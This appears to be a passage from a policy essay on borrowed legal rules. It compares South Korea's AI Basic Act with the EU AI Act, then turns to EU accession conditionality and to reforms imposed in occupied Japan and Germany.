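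The Act covers AI that may significantly affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights in listed areas such as hiring, lending, medical devices, energy and transport. Companies that provide such AI must manage its risks, explain its results as far as technically feasible, protect users, arrange human oversight and keep records. The Act sets separate duties for labelling AI-generated content and for the safety of very large models.

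South Korea's drafters left out much of the EU AI Act's division of duties. The Act gives different duties to the provider that develops a system, the distributor that passes it on and the deployer that uses it in its work. The Korean statute puts nearly all its duties on a single group, "AI business operators", which includes those who develop AI and those who use AI developed by others to provide products or services. Many readers took the second kind to mean deployers, such as a bank that uses a scoring tool.

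By 2025 the EU was considering a delay to its own high-risk duties, and Korean critics feared that the Act would burden almost every industry. The ministry chose to narrow the Act through a decree and guidelines instead of asking legislators to amend it. It published drafts in September 2025 and final versions the following January. Its guideline on high-impact AI stresses the word "provide" in the definition of an operator. A company that uses AI only for its own business therefore counts as a "user" rather than an operator, and is one of the parties that operators have to protect.

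Legislators had helped to create this problem. Except for the assessment of a system's impact on people's rights, the statute's protections already went to "users", defined as those who receive AI products or services. The EU's Act, on which the statute was modelled, protects affected persons, meaning anyone the system affects, whether or not they have dealt with the company that made it. Once the ministry counted deployers as users, the statute protected a hospital from its software supplier instead of protecting patients from the hospital's software.

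Park suspects that the ministry's history contributed to this. A telephone company has power over its subscribers, including businesses, so telecommunications law protects users from carriers. A developer of medical software rarely has such power over a large hospital, which can protect itself in the contract. If Park is right, the ministry localized a foreign rule by fitting it into a practice it knew well, as Acharya's theory would predict, but the result was unwelcome because that practice already had its own purpose.

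South Korea would probably also count as receptive by Berkowitz and colleagues' definition, since the ministry ran four expert task forces between 2020 and 2023 and enlisted about 80 experts for the regulations. Despite this study and adaptation, the original purpose did not survive intact.

### A hiring tool under both laws

Park illustrates the difference with a tool that selects job applicants. One company develops it, a start-up resells it without changes, an employer uses it, and a person applies for a job.

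| Party | EU AI Act | South Korea's Act, as the ministry reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Provider. Must meet the high-risk requirements and design the tool so that people can oversee it | Operator. Must manage risks, explain results, protect users, arrange human oversight and keep records |
| Reseller | Distributor. Must check the CE mark and not pass on a tool that breaks the rules | Operator. Has most of the developer's duties and must try to assess the tool's impact on rights |
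| Employer | Deployer. Must oversee and monitor the tool and tell applicants that it is in use | User. Is owed notice and protection |
| Applicant | Affected person. The duties exist for this person's benefit | Affected person. Mostly outside the binding duties |

Suppose a hiring tool has learned to mark down people with a gap in their employment and so rejects many mothers. The employer is best placed to notice, since it knows who applied and who got an interview. Under the EU's rules, the employer must have somebody oversee the tool and monitor how it works, and rejected applicants at least know that a tool was used and can complain about it.

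In South Korea, the developer and the reseller must monitor the tool while it is in use, although neither sees the applications unless the employer shares them. They must also notify the employer that the product uses AI, which the employer presumably already knows, having chosen it. The ministry's guidelines recommend considering affected persons, and even collecting their opinions every three or six months, but Park finds no basis for this in the statute. The applicant may still have a claim under other Korean laws, such as those on employment or personal data.

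The Korean duties also apply to fewer tools. The ministry's guideline treats hiring as high-impact only if it is fully automated, so a tool is exempt if a recruiter makes the final choice, even if the recruiter nearly always follows the tool's ranking. Under the EU Act, a recruiter's involvement can't alone exempt a tool, because the Act requires human oversight of high-risk tools. For now, though, we can compare only the written rules, because the EU's duties for recruitment don't apply until December 2027.

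Colorado's replacement law also requires less than the European one, but it keeps the employer answerable to the applicant, so its protections still reach the person at risk.

### Other misplaced duties, and two that survived

Several other Korean duties fall on companies that can't carry them out well. Under the guidelines, developers should run regular checks, collect feedback and train the businesses that build on their models. A developer that sells to ten hospitals could do some of this, but one that publishes an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, may not know who its users are.

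The assessment of a system's impact on people's rights has a similar problem. The EU gives this task to deployers, and the American government gives it to the federal agencies that use AI. South Korea instead expects companies to assess a product before they provide it, so a reseller would have to imagine how a future customer might use the tool, and on whom. Under the statute, companies only have to make an effort to do the assessment, and nobody can fine them for skipping it. However, state bodies must give preference to products that have an assessment, which may encourage companies to write one even if it contains little useful information.

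The Act's labelling rules also don't apply to ordinary people who use AI tools, although they make most deepfakes. As written, the Act requires companies to tell users that content they have just generated is artificial. The ministry's regulations brought this requirement closer to its purpose. Content that stays inside an AI service needs only a label on the screen, but content that people download or share must carry a mark that a person or a machine can read. For deepfakes, a person must be able to see or hear the mark. It can therefore warn strangers who come across the content later. Park notes that anyone can crop a visible mark out of a picture, so the protection is still weak.

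The duty closest to a safety framework changed little during the rulemaking. Developers of the largest systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life, set up a way to respond to accidents, and report the results to the minister. The decree applies this duty to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure in most American state laws, if they also use state-of-the-art technology and could broadly affect life, safety or rights. No Korean model had reached that size by early 2026. Park criticises the guideline as vague and the threshold as out of date, because developers can now improve a model by giving it more computing power while it runs. But the duty has a reasonable chance of working as intended, because it falls on the company that trains the model and can withhold it.

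The ministry also lets makers of digital medical products, self-driving cars, self-navigating ships and nuclear facilities comply with their own industry's laws in place of some or all of the high-impact duties. This may protect people better than a general AI law would, because those industries' regulators already know the equipment. It also narrows what the general law covers. The ministry said in January 2026 that few existing uses apart from highly automated cars counted as high-impact, and that the high-impact rules were meant for future risks.

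### The view that the resemblance is superficial

Park's argument assumes that South Korea borrowed the EU's law and then damaged it. *Korea's New AI Law*, an analysis by Lee-Makiyama, Parc and Lozano for the Brussels think tank ECIPE, argues that South Korea borrowed little. It accepts that both laws classify uses by risk and require transparency, but calls these similarities "merely superficial".

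They point out that the Korean Act bans nothing, requires no outside body to certify a high-impact system, and puts industrial policy in the same statute as regulation. They see the EU's pre-launch checks as effectively a licensing system, whereas the Korean approach resembles antitrust enforcement, where the authorities mostly step in afterwards. They consider it closer to American executive orders that promote AI. They also report that Korean businesses largely welcomed the law and were more disappointed by the lack of clear funding.

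Lee-Makiyama and colleagues wrote before the decree and guidelines appeared, and parts of their analysis don't fit the statute. They say at one point that developers have no specific transparency or record-keeping duties, but the Act contains both, and they describe its transparency duties elsewhere. They also read the Act as covering companies that develop or offer AI but not those that only use it, and the ministry later adopted a similar reading. The ministry's interpretation was therefore not as strange as Park makes it sound, even if it left job applicants with little protection.

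The two accounts agree on most of the facts. South Korea adopted the categories and the general plan, but made the duties and penalties much lighter. Whether the parts it kept can work without the parts it dropped matters more than whether the result counts as a European law. Park, who never wanted the EU model, thinks a lighter law still has to specify who must protect whom. Without the EU's long list of roles, which a drafter might cut as a detail to save businesses trouble, the ministry had to assign the duties itself.

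### Fines, complaints and plans to amend the Act

The maximum fine under the Korean Act is 30 million won, about $20,000. Lee-Makiyama and colleagues compare this with the EU's maximum of €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, but the EU figure is for banned practices, a category the Korean Act doesn't have. For breaches of high-risk duties, the EU's maximum is at least €15 million, about 700 times the Korean one.

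According to Lee-Makiyama and colleagues, the Korean ministry can fine companies only for failing to tell users about AI, not appointing a local representative if they are foreign, or disobeying an order. A developer that neglects its risk assessment would therefore face a fine only if it ignored an order to correct this. The ministry can also order a company to suspend a service, which would cost a large firm far more than the 30 million won fine if the firm obeyed.

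The ministry announced a one-year grace period for enforcement from January 2026, during which it investigates only serious matters such as deaths or human rights abuses. A legislator had proposed delaying the regulatory parts of the Act for three years, but her bill failed to win support in committee.

Start-ups complained in late 2025 that the law was a burden, that they knew too little about it and that they weren't ready for it. An association of American software companies asked the government to clarify which duties belonged to developers and which to deployers. Park says that Seoul considered such requests carefully, partly because of its alliance and trade with the United States. Activists, by contrast, said in January 2026 that the law ignored citizens' safety and rights.

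Even the Presidential Council on National AI Strategy, which the Act itself had given a legal basis, criticized the Act. In its AI Action Plan, completed in February 2026, the council said that the regulatory provisions lacked clarity, fairness, enforceability and consistency with other countries' rules. It had considered asking for a delay, and called its plan to amend the Act after it took effect a "second-best approach". It told the ministry to change the protected party from "user" to "affected person" and to divide the duties clearly among developers, distributors and deployers.

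By spring 2026 the ministry had set up a task force to draft the amendments, and Park was unsure how much of the list would survive. Courts could also correct the problem, because the ministry's guidelines don't bind them and a judge might decide that "use" includes deployers. From 28 February 2027, a separate law will require public bodies that use AI to assess its impact, which puts that duty on the party that knows how it will use the system.

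### Signs that a rule has lost its function

South Korea's problems suggest some checks for a regulator or researcher who suspects a borrowed rule no longer works. These checks add to the comparison of actor, trigger, evidence and consequence that drafters can make in advance, by covering what happens once the rule is in force.

One warning sign is that the law gives duties to someone who can't control the risk. An investigator can check by taking one likely harm, such as the hiring tool rejecting qualified mothers, and listing everyone who could have prevented it at the time. If the law's main duties fall on someone who isn't on the list, they are probably misplaced. Park suggests giving them to whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. For the hiring tool, that will sometimes be the developer, if the fault lies in the training data, and sometimes the employer.

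Another sign is that the rule produces no useful evidence. Companies may file many documents that would read the same whether or not anything had gone wrong. A researcher could ask a reseller for its impact assessments for a hospital and a supermarket chain. If they are identical, the reseller wrote them without considering either customer. For a safety framework, the equivalent would be test results that stay the same even when the model changes.

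Evidence is useful only if someone who receives it can act on it. In the Korean hiring case, the person with a reason to object doesn't get the notice, and the developer who might fix the tool doesn't see the results. Investigators can look for decisions that changed because of the rule, such as a developer delaying a release, an employer withdrawing a tool, or someone reconsidering an applicant's case. They should also ask what the regulator could do if a company refused to cooperate, and whether that would matter to the company.

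Finding no such decision doesn't prove that the law has failed, because a developer that expects an inspection may fix a fault early and leave no record. The Korean Act has also been in its grace period since it took effect, so a lack of orders and fines in 2026 is little evidence of whether it can work. Researchers can partly solve this problem by measuring the harm directly. They could send an employer pairs of invented applications that differ only in a career gap, before and after the grace period ends, and see whether the tool treats them more equally. They would also need to test employers that the Act doesn't cover, because companies may improve their tools for reasons unrelated to the law.

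## What becomes of rules adopted out of dependence

South Korea would have lost little by ignoring the EU's model. Other governments adopt foreign law because they want something from whoever wrote it, such as EU membership, a trade deal or access to foreign banks. Making such a benefit depend on adopting a rule is called conditionality. Unlike a government under military occupation, a government in this position can still refuse, but it may care much more about the benefit than the rule. If so, it has little reason to keep the rule working once it has the benefit.

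The EU's eastern enlargement is a good test of this. Ten formerly communist countries adopted the EU's existing body of law (the *acquis*) before joining in 2004 and 2007. Researchers could see what these countries did once the EU could no longer refuse them membership. The studies predate AI law, so they can only suggest what to expect from a borrowed AI rule.

### When a government accepts the offer

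In *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe*, Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2017) re-examine the external incentives model, which they had developed to explain the EU's eastern enlargement. In this model, the EU offers a candidate country a reward for meeting its conditions. The country's government weighs the reward against the domestic disadvantages of complying, and complies if the reward outweighs them. If it doesn't, the EU usually withholds the reward without further punishment.

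The model predicts that a government is more likely to comply when:

- The reward is large and close. Membership brings money and votes in the EU, so it attracts governments more than a looser partnership does.
- The conditions are clear, and the EU has shown that it will insist on them.
- The government believes both the promise and the threat. It must expect to get the reward if it complies and to go without if it doesn't.
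- The cost at home is low. Compliance may lose the government votes, anger people who can block the law, or require money and staff that it doesn't have.

The EU is strong and has little need of a small new member, so it can easily turn one away. This makes its threat to reject a country that doesn't meet its conditions more believable, but it also makes its promise of membership less believable, because it could reject a country that has done everything it asked.

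Invented numbers can illustrate this, though Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier don't use a formula. Suppose a government values membership at 100 and expects to lose 30 in money and support by adopting a set of rules. Its gain from complying is the value of membership multiplied by the increase in its chance of getting it.

| Situation | Value of reward | Chance if it complies | Chance if it refuses | Gain from complying | Complies at a cost of 30? |
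|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm promise and firm threat | 100 | 90% | 10% | 80 | Yes |
| Doubtful promise | 100 | 30% | 10% | 20 | No |
| Doubtful threat | 100 | 90% | 70% | 20 | No |
| Smaller reward, soon and almost certain | 40 | 95% | 5% | 36 | Yes |

Now suppose the country has joined. Of the original 30, passing the law cost 2, building a regulator cost 13, and letting the regulator do its job costs 15. Membership is safe, so the only remaining penalty is a fine of 20. If the government repealed the law, the EU would notice nine times out of ten, so the expected fine would be 18. Keeping the law on the books costs almost nothing, so the government keeps it. If the government stops enforcing the law, the EU might notice one time in four, so the expected fine is 5, while the government saves 15.

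A government that follows these incentives will therefore keep the law on the books but stop enforcing it. This is isomorphic mimicry, even if the government originally meant to enforce the law. But suppose the regulator already has trained staff, and local companies or voters would punish the government for weakening it. The net cost of enforcement might then fall from 15 to 4, which is less than the expected fine, so the government would keep enforcing the law.

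### Promises that candidates stopped believing

Events before accession fit the model fairly well. Macedonia became an EU candidate in 2005 and passed many laws to match the EU's. The European Commission recommended starting negotiations, but Greece blocked them from 2009 because of a dispute over Macedonia's name. From 2010 Macedonia adopted EU rules more slowly, though the pace picked up briefly when the dispute seemed close to ending.

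Turkey began negotiations to join the EU in 2005, but France and Austria announced referendums on its membership, and polls found that most EU citizens opposed its entry even if it met the conditions. Turkey later began to undo its reforms. By contrast, Croatia had a credible reward close at hand, and it cooperated with the war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia when the EU made the start of its negotiations depend on the arrest of General Ante Gotovina.

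Several of these demands touched national identity or the government's own hold on power. An AI law would usually be much easier for a government to accept, so a weaker promise might be enough to get one passed. In *The External Incentives Model Embedded*, Buscaneanu and Li (2024) apply the model to Ukraine, Moldova, Georgia, Armenia and Azerbaijan. They also think the type of cost matters, and separate regulatory costs from the costs of domestic transformation.

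### Empty shells

Dimitrova (2010), in *The new member states of the EU in the aftermath of enlargement*, writes that candidates passed so many laws so quickly that politicians and the public had little chance to debate them. She expects politicians, officials and well-connected businesspeople to reopen debate over these laws after accession, when the EU has lost its strongest threat.

An imported rule can then have one of three outcomes. The government may repeal it, which Dimitrova calls reversal. People may adjust their everyday practice to match it, which she calls institutionalization. Or the rule may become an empty shell, which formally remains in place while people follow other, unwritten rules.

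Dimitrova expects the outcome to depend partly on whether the rule belongs to the *acquis*, the body of EU law. A member state that repeals such a law risks a court case, so opponents are more likely to leave it in place and work around it. The EU also required some things only of candidates, such as an independent civil service, and a new member can drop these with few consequences. Slovakia and Poland abolished the civil service authorities they had created, and the Czech Republic postponed its civil service reform. Dimitrova's example of empty shells comes from unfinished research on Bulgaria's cultural heritage, where written and unwritten rules existed side by side.

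Dimitrova offers these as hypotheses for others to test, with a few examples. She also suggests that researchers look for supporting regulations, action plans and manuals as a sign that a rule has taken hold. This is practical because researchers can collect such documents from many countries, but a government that passes a law only for show could publish a manual for the same reason. For an AI law, inspection records would be more convincing.

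### Dead letters in four countries

In *Three Worlds of Compliance or Four?*, Falkner and Treib (2007) examined what happened in practice to three EU laws on working time and equal treatment at work in the Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovakia and Slovenia. In 2005 and 2006, their team interviewed officials and held focus groups with people the laws affected or their representatives.

The three laws were directives, which set a result that each member state must achieve but leave the state to write its own law. Each government therefore keeps the rule's purpose but changes its form.

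The four countries argued a good deal at home over how to write the EU directives into national law. Slovakia's centre-right government used all the flexibility that the working-time directive allowed, while Czech unions and a centre-left government rejected employers' demands for more. Hungary and Slovenia banned more kinds of discrimination than the EU required. The Czech parliament failed to pass a general anti-discrimination law, which left the country without a proper equality body. Overall, though, Falkner and Treib found that the four had written the directives into national law considerably better than the older members had.

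Enforcement was much worse. Many people worked longer than the law allowed, often because they needed the money. Some employers avoided hiring young women who might become pregnant. Few workers complained, because they didn't know their rights or feared for their jobs. A first court ruling could take up to three years in the Czech Republic. Labour inspectors concentrated on workplace safety and undeclared work, and many had technical training that didn't prepare them to judge a discrimination case. Falkner and Treib call laws like these "dead letters".

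Falkner and Treib also examined whether new members neglected EU law as revenge, out of resentment at the pressure to adopt it, and found no clear evidence that they did. New members kept working to write directives into national law after accession, and the obstacles to applying EU rules also hampered domestic laws. Ireland and Italy, two older members, had a similar pattern. The rules therefore seem to have failed because enforcement was weak in general, not because people objected to their origin.

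These laws were worded and debated domestically, yet they often changed little. That is a serious problem for the idea that rebuilding a rule's form will protect its purpose. But the study covers only three labour laws in four countries, soon after accession.

### A better record than the model predicted

Later research found that the new members did surprisingly well in most other fields. In *Larger and more law abiding?*, Börzel and Sedelmeier (2017) counted reasoned opinions from 1978 to 2015. The Commission sends these formal notices when it believes a member state has broken EU law and informal talks have failed. For each enlargement, the study compared the new members' average over their first ten years with the existing members' median over the same period.

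The eastern members generally received fewer reasoned opinions than the older ones. Latvia, Lithuania and Slovakia had some of the best records in the EU, while Poland had one of the worst. Greece, Spain and Portugal, which joined in the 1980s, had more than twice as many infringements as the existing members by their sixth year. Like the eastern countries, they had weak administrations and were poorer than the existing members, so wealth and administrative quality don't explain why the eastern countries did better.

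This result contradicts the external incentives model. Sedelmeier helped write both the model and the study, and he and Schimmelfennig call the good compliance record puzzling. They had expected compliance to decline after accession. They expected a smaller decline for market law than for democratic standards, because the Commission can take a member state to court over market law and the court can fine it.

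Counting official notices could miss the failures that Falkner and Treib found. The Commission relies heavily on citizens, companies and campaign groups to report when a law isn't being applied. If workers in a country are afraid to complain, the Commission may receive few reports and send few notices. Börzel and Sedelmeier acknowledge this risk, though they know of no evidence that the data are biased in favour of particular countries.

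Studies of how countries apply the law in practice are a better check. According to Börzel and Sedelmeier, *Notified and substantive compliance with EU law in enlarged Europe* (Zhelyazkova, Kaya and Schrama, 2017) covered 24 directives on the internal market, the environment, social policy, and justice and home affairs. The eastern members were no worse than the older ones at applying them, except in social policy. Falkner and Treib took their cases from that field, so the two studies are compatible. Dead letters were a real problem in social policy but were not typical of EU law in the east.

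However, the comparison is with older members, which also break EU law, so matching them doesn't prove that a rule achieved its purpose. If an air quality directive worked equally badly in France and Hungary, the Hungarian version would count as no worse.

### Trained staff

The new members may have done well partly because they had built specialist offices to handle EU law. Before accession, they had to write large amounts of it into national law quickly, so governments trained officials to do this. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier report qualified evidence that the countries with the more sophisticated offices complied better afterwards, even though their administrations as a whole were less efficient than those of the older members. In the worked example, these offices are part of the 13 that the government has already spent, so closing them saves less than never having built them.

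Greece, Spain and Portugal had not faced the same conditions before they joined. Börzel and Sedelmeier tested whether this could explain the difference and got mixed results. Conditionality had no significant effect in one of their three statistical models. In another, its effect was significant only when they controlled for national wealth instead of the quality of the bureaucracy, and in the third it was significant with either control. The test also can't distinguish conditionality from anything else special about the eastern enlargement.

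An office that can draft laws isn't necessarily able to enforce them. The four countries in Falkner and Treib's study drafted laws well but had too few inspectors who understood discrimination. An EU candidate country preparing for the AI Act could repeat this mistake by hiring lawyers to translate the text but nobody who can examine a recruitment tool.

### Continued monitoring

Before countries joined the EU, the European Commission regularly assessed their progress. Börzel and Sedelmeier suggest that these assessments taught politicians to connect compliance with being a deserving member, so pro-European governments kept complying after their countries joined. If they are right, a reward can change what a government wants as well as what it does. But the same evidence could also be explained by governments fearing court cases or finding many market rules easy to comply with.

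Governments can breach democratic standards when the penalty is hard to use. Under Article 7 of the EU treaty, member states can suspend some of another member's rights for serious breaches, but only after all the others agree that a breach has occurred. Hungary's government since 2010 and Poland's from 2015 weakened checks on their own power, and the EU could not reverse the damage.

The Commission had more success where Hungary had also broken an ordinary EU law. When Hungary forced judges to retire early, the Commission challenged this through the usual infringement procedure. The government eventually complied, but it compensated the judges instead of giving them their jobs back, so this did little to restore the independence of the courts. Even a credible penalty can produce formal compliance without the intended effect if the law behind it covers only part of the problem.

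Rules against money laundering have spread through a different kind of monitoring. In 2000 the Financial Action Task Force, a standard-setting body founded by rich countries, published a list of 15 countries and territories it considered uncooperative. Several were small islands with large offshore banking industries. A small state's banks usually need accounts at large foreign banks to move dollars, and the foreign banks may decide that a customer from a listed country isn't worth the risk. Being listed can therefore hurt a country even if no government imposes sanctions.

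The political scientist Jason Sharman, in *Power and Discourse in Policy Diffusion* (2008), attributes the spread of anti-money-laundering laws among small and developing states to blacklisting and imitation. His account explains why a government might adopt the rules without having a serious laundering problem or expecting the rules to solve one.

The external incentives model applies here too, but the incentive to satisfy the monitors continues, because a government can lose its good standing with foreign banks at any time, whereas a country receives EU membership only once. What the government does depends on what the monitors check. If they ask for a statute and an office that receives reports of suspicious payments, they will get both. But an office can receive thousands of reports and act on none, so the monitors would also have to check whether anybody investigates them.

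### People at home who gain from enforcement

The difference between social policy and other EU law may come from who benefits from the rules. A manufacturer that pays to meet a product standard has a reason to report a competitor that doesn't, and can afford a lawyer, whereas a worker who reports her employer risks her job. Unions could complain for her, but in 2004 only 17 percent of Hungarian employees belonged to one, compared with around 80 percent in Denmark and Sweden. Of the four countries in Falkner and Treib's study, only Hungary let organisations start certain discrimination proceedings without an individual victim taking part. Neither Falkner and Treib nor Zhelyazkova and colleagues tested this explanation directly across all four policy areas, but it fits what they found.

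Those who benefit from patent law are well able to defend their interests. Jean-Frédéric Morin and Richard Gold's *An Integrated Model of Legal Transplantation* (2014) studies how coercion, trade agreements and training spread foreign intellectual property standards, including patent standards, among developing countries. These routes can reinforce one another. For example, a government might accept stronger patent rules in a trade agreement it signs to avoid a tariff, then send its patent examiners on courses where they learn to see those rules as good practice.

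A patent owner can go to court without waiting for an inspector, so a patent law is less likely to go unenforced, provided that the courts work. But the owner is often a foreign company. Enforcing its patents may be enough if the law is meant to protect its inventions, but the law could still fail if it is meant to encourage local inventors. A dependent government may accept such a law for the sake of its exports, with no strong view about which purpose it serves.

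Both accounts mainly explain why governments adopted the rules, so they are weaker evidence than the EU studies of what the rules achieved. They do suggest that rules adopted out of dependence need not be neglected. Outsiders can keep up the pressure, and private owners can sue to enforce their own rights, but the rules will then serve those outsiders or owners.

### What this means for the AI Act in candidate countries

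Countries that want to join the EU will have to apply the AI Act, because it is now part of the *acquis*, the body of EU law. Translating it early may please the Commission, but as a regulation it will apply directly once they are members anyway. Each member state must still name the authorities that enforce it, including at least one to supervise AI systems on its market and at least one to oversee the bodies that certify them.

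A candidate country can openly postpone binding rules. In a white paper of June 2024, Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation proposed giving companies voluntary tools to help them prepare, then passing a law based on the EU's AI Act. This counts as an intention to align, but a job applicant in Kyiv could not rely on it for legal protection. It may still be a better use of a small ministry's time than writing a statute that nobody can enforce, if the preparation includes training the future regulators.

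The external incentives model gives some reasons to expect delay. The EU postponed its own duties for high-risk AI partly because national authorities weren't ready, so a candidate may reasonably doubt that the EU would refuse it membership for being late too. The postponement has also made the conditions less clear. A government that expects to join in the 2030s, if at all, loses little by waiting.

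Dimitrova's hypotheses suggest that, after accession, a new member would be more likely to leave its AI authority without money than to defy the Act openly. Police forces and welfare offices that use AI might quietly prefer this, as might the companies that sell the systems. The Commission would take longer to notice that an authority with a director and a website had no engineers than to notice that a country had no authority at all.

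The risk differs between parts of the Act. The safety-framework duty should be relatively secure after accession, because the AI Office in Brussels enforces the rules for general-purpose models. North Macedonia would not need its own biological weapons experts for OpenAI to face an inspection. Before accession, a national copy of the duty would have little force in such a small market.

The rules for hiring tools look more vulnerable. Like the labour laws that were adopted but not applied, they depend on national authorities and protect people who may not know why they were rejected and may hesitate to challenge a potential employer. Safety rules for AI in machinery or medical devices are closer to the market law that new members applied well, since regulators already inspect those products and competitors have a reason to complain.

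EU assessors could test for this before a candidate country joins, while the promise of membership still gives the EU its greatest influence. They could ask the country's authority to examine a hiring tool already in use, explain what it found and say what it would order the employer to do. They could also check whether a union or campaign group can bring a complaint when no applicant is willing to come forward. If a payment or the next stage of negotiations depended on the results, the government would have a reason to build a working regulator, and some of the regulator's staff would probably remain after accession.

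## What becomes of rules imposed under occupation

A government seeking EU membership can refuse the terms, but one under military occupation usually can't, because a foreign army controls its territory and can dismiss officials who object. Many people would expect laws imposed this way to last only until the occupation ends.

Japan is the best test of that belief. The Allies, in practice mostly the Americans, occupied it from 1945 until April 1952 and imposed reforms on almost every part of its government. Some of these reforms lasted and others didn't. The country and the occupier were the same for all of them, so something else must explain the difference.

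### Six reforms in occupied Japan

| Reform | How foreign its form was | Who gained at home | What Japanese officials changed | After 1952 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution (1946) | American draft, but for a parliamentary monarchy | The left got a ban on war, and conservatives kept the emperor | Added a second chamber, removed state ownership of land | Never amended |
| Land reform (1946) | Not an American institution | Tenants who became owners | Wrote a first, weaker version themselves | Kept |
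| Competition law (1947) | American model, but stricter | Mostly scattered customers and small firms | Took part in many revisions | Weakened in 1953, strengthened later |
| Securities commission (1948) | Independent commission on American lines | Scattered investors | Unclear | Abolished in August 1952 |
| Local police (1947) | Town forces under civilian commissions | Some local politicians | Little, since the Americans settled the main design | Replaced by prefectural forces in 1954 |
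| School boards (1948) | Locally elected boards | Teachers' unions and local activists | A Japanese reform committee also proposed elected boards | Elections ended in 1956, but the boards stayed |

Japan's constitution had the most openly foreign origin. In February 1946, a Japanese draft that left sovereignty with the emperor leaked to the press. General Douglas MacArthur, who headed the occupation, gave his staff a week to write another. They presented their draft in English to a shocked Japanese government, which soon learned it would have to justify every change.

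Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, in *Baghdad, Tokyo, Kabul* (2008), call the making of Japan's postwar constitution collusion more than imposition. Japanese negotiators won a second chamber of parliament, which the Americans had not planned, removed a clause that would have made all land ultimately the property of the state, and limited some rights to Japanese nationals. They also put the text into everyday Japanese, whereas the 1889 constitution was in an archaic legal style that few people could follow. Elkins and colleagues think the everyday language helped the constitution last, because people can defend a rule only if they can tell when the government has broken it.

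Both sides hid where the draft came from. MacArthur wanted to keep the emperor on the throne, and other Allied governments that wanted him punished would have interfered if they had known who was writing the text. Japanese ministers wanted to avoid embarrassment, and one of them steered the draft through parliament as a Japanese document. When the draft's origin became public some years later, conservatives stepped up their attacks on the constitution. These attacks, which were at least partly origin backlash, failed.

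The attempt to amend the constitution failed because conservatives needed two-thirds of parliament to propose an amendment, and the Socialists held enough seats to stop them. The Socialists would have liked to change other parts of the constitution, but they wanted to protect Article 9, which renounces war, and a new constitution might have removed it. In 1960 the prime minister, Nobusuke Kishi, forced a revised security treaty with the United States through parliament while the opposition was absent. Thousands of Japanese citizens protested in defense of the American-drafted constitution, and he resigned. In 2008 Elkins and colleagues expected an amendment within a few years, but none had passed by 2025.

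### Farmland, police and schools

The Japanese agriculture ministry prepared its own land reform in late 1945, but the Americans thought it too weak and pressed for a stronger law, which parliament passed in October 1946. The state bought land from absentee landlords, and from resident landlords who owned more than a set amount, then sold it cheaply to the tenants who farmed it. The share of farmland farmed by tenants fell from nearly half to about a tenth. Japanese legislators confirmed the result in a new Agricultural Land Act in 1952, when undoing the reform would have meant taking farms from millions of voters.

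Far fewer people stood to lose from changing the police. The law of 1947 gave each city and larger town its own force under a civilian commission. Small towns struggled to pay for their forces, and from 1951 they could give them up. In 1954 parliament merged the local forces into prefectural ones, with a national agency above them. Parliament kept civilian commissions, so part of the American form survived, although local control mostly ended.

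Much the same happened in education. From 1948 voters elected local school boards, but in 1956 parliament let mayors and governors appoint the members instead. Teachers' unions fought the change and lost. The boards had some organised supporters, but they were in opposition and could not block an ordinary law, whereas the Socialists could block a constitutional amendment. Whether an imposed rule survives therefore depends on how hard it is to repeal as well as on who supports it.

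### Competition law and the securities commission

*独占禁止法第1条の起草過程とその背景および意義*, a Japanese study, lists the main steps in drafting the country's competition law. In November 1945 the Americans told the Japanese government to prepare one. The Americans rejected an outline that the commerce ministry offered in January 1946. In March an American mission under Corwin Edwards recommended antitrust legislation, and in August the occupation authorities presented a draft by an American official named Kime. The bill then went through numerous revisions, which *Antitrust in Japan* (First 2000) traces in detail.

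The resulting Antimonopoly Act of 1947 was stricter than American law; for example, it generally stopped industrial companies from owning shares in one another. Before and during the war, the Japanese state had required many industries to form cartels, so PYMNTS's *The 2013 Amendments to Japan's Anti-Monopoly Act* describes the Act as shock therapy. It adds that some Japanese officials who had worked with the Americans welcomed the law, but that its opponents soon counter-attacked.

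In 1953 parliament relaxed the Act to allow cartels in recessions and for modernising an industry, provided companies got permission. In *Policy transfer and its limits*, Ohata and Kurosawa call Japan's system for registering such cartels the most institutionalised in the world in the second half of the twentieth century. Edwards later compared 11 countries and found that Japan required companies to report the most kinds of agreement. The register both authorised and contained cartels, so the law survived in part, though not in the way the Americans had wanted. The Fair Trade Commission, which enforced the Act, usually lost its disputes with the trade ministry.

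But the Commission and most of the Act survived, which made a recovery possible. In 2005 parliament raised the financial penalties, introduced leniency for companies that confess, and gave the Commission stronger powers to investigate. According to *Competition Law and Policy of Japan*, most of the Act now corresponds to American antitrust law, apart from "uniquely Japanese" rules on unfair trade practices. First concludes from the drafting history that the institutions enforcing competition law matter more than the wording of the prohibitions. The Act's later history supports him, because the trade ministry had kept the law weak for decades, and it became stronger once politicians backed the Commission.

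Japan's securities commission lasted just over four years. The *Securities and Exchanges Law* (1947) provided for it, and it began work on 7 May 1948, according to JACAR, a Japanese archive of historical records. Its three members had five-year terms and could make their own rules, hold public hearings and report to parliament every year through the finance minister. In August 1951, while Japan was still occupied, a government advisory committee recommended abolishing the commission, complaining that such bodies had needlessly swollen the bureaucracy in the name of economic democracy. The government abolished it on 1 August 1952, three months after Japan regained independence, and gave its work to two sections of the finance ministry.

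"Economic democracy" was the occupation's slogan, so the committee may have been objecting politely to an American idea. It may also have been sincere about cost. Either way, the ministry gained from the abolition. Japan did not create another securities watchdog until 1992, after a series of scandals. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Independent’ Markets Overseer Proposed* (1991) reported that the new body was supposed to act independently of the finance ministry but remain under the finance minister's authority.

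### West Germany writes its own competition law

The Allies also imposed competition rules on occupied Germany in 1947, and there too, powerful industrialists were used to cartels. But some German economists and lawyers had wanted such rules long before the Allies arrived. The Freiburg school, whose best-known members were Walter Eucken and Franz Böhm, taught that the state should protect competition because private economic power can threaten freedom as much as public power can. Ludwig Erhard, West Germany's economics minister from 1949, shared much of this view.

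Haley's *Antitrust in Germany and Japan* notes that Japan kept the antitrust law imposed during the occupation, while West Germany replaced its occupation law with one of its own after a decade of debate. The West German parliament passed the Act against Restraints of Competition in 1957, and it took effect the next year. Industry fought the Act hard and won many exceptions, and there was no proper merger control until 1973. Even so, the Act prohibited cartels in principle and created a federal office to enforce the ban.

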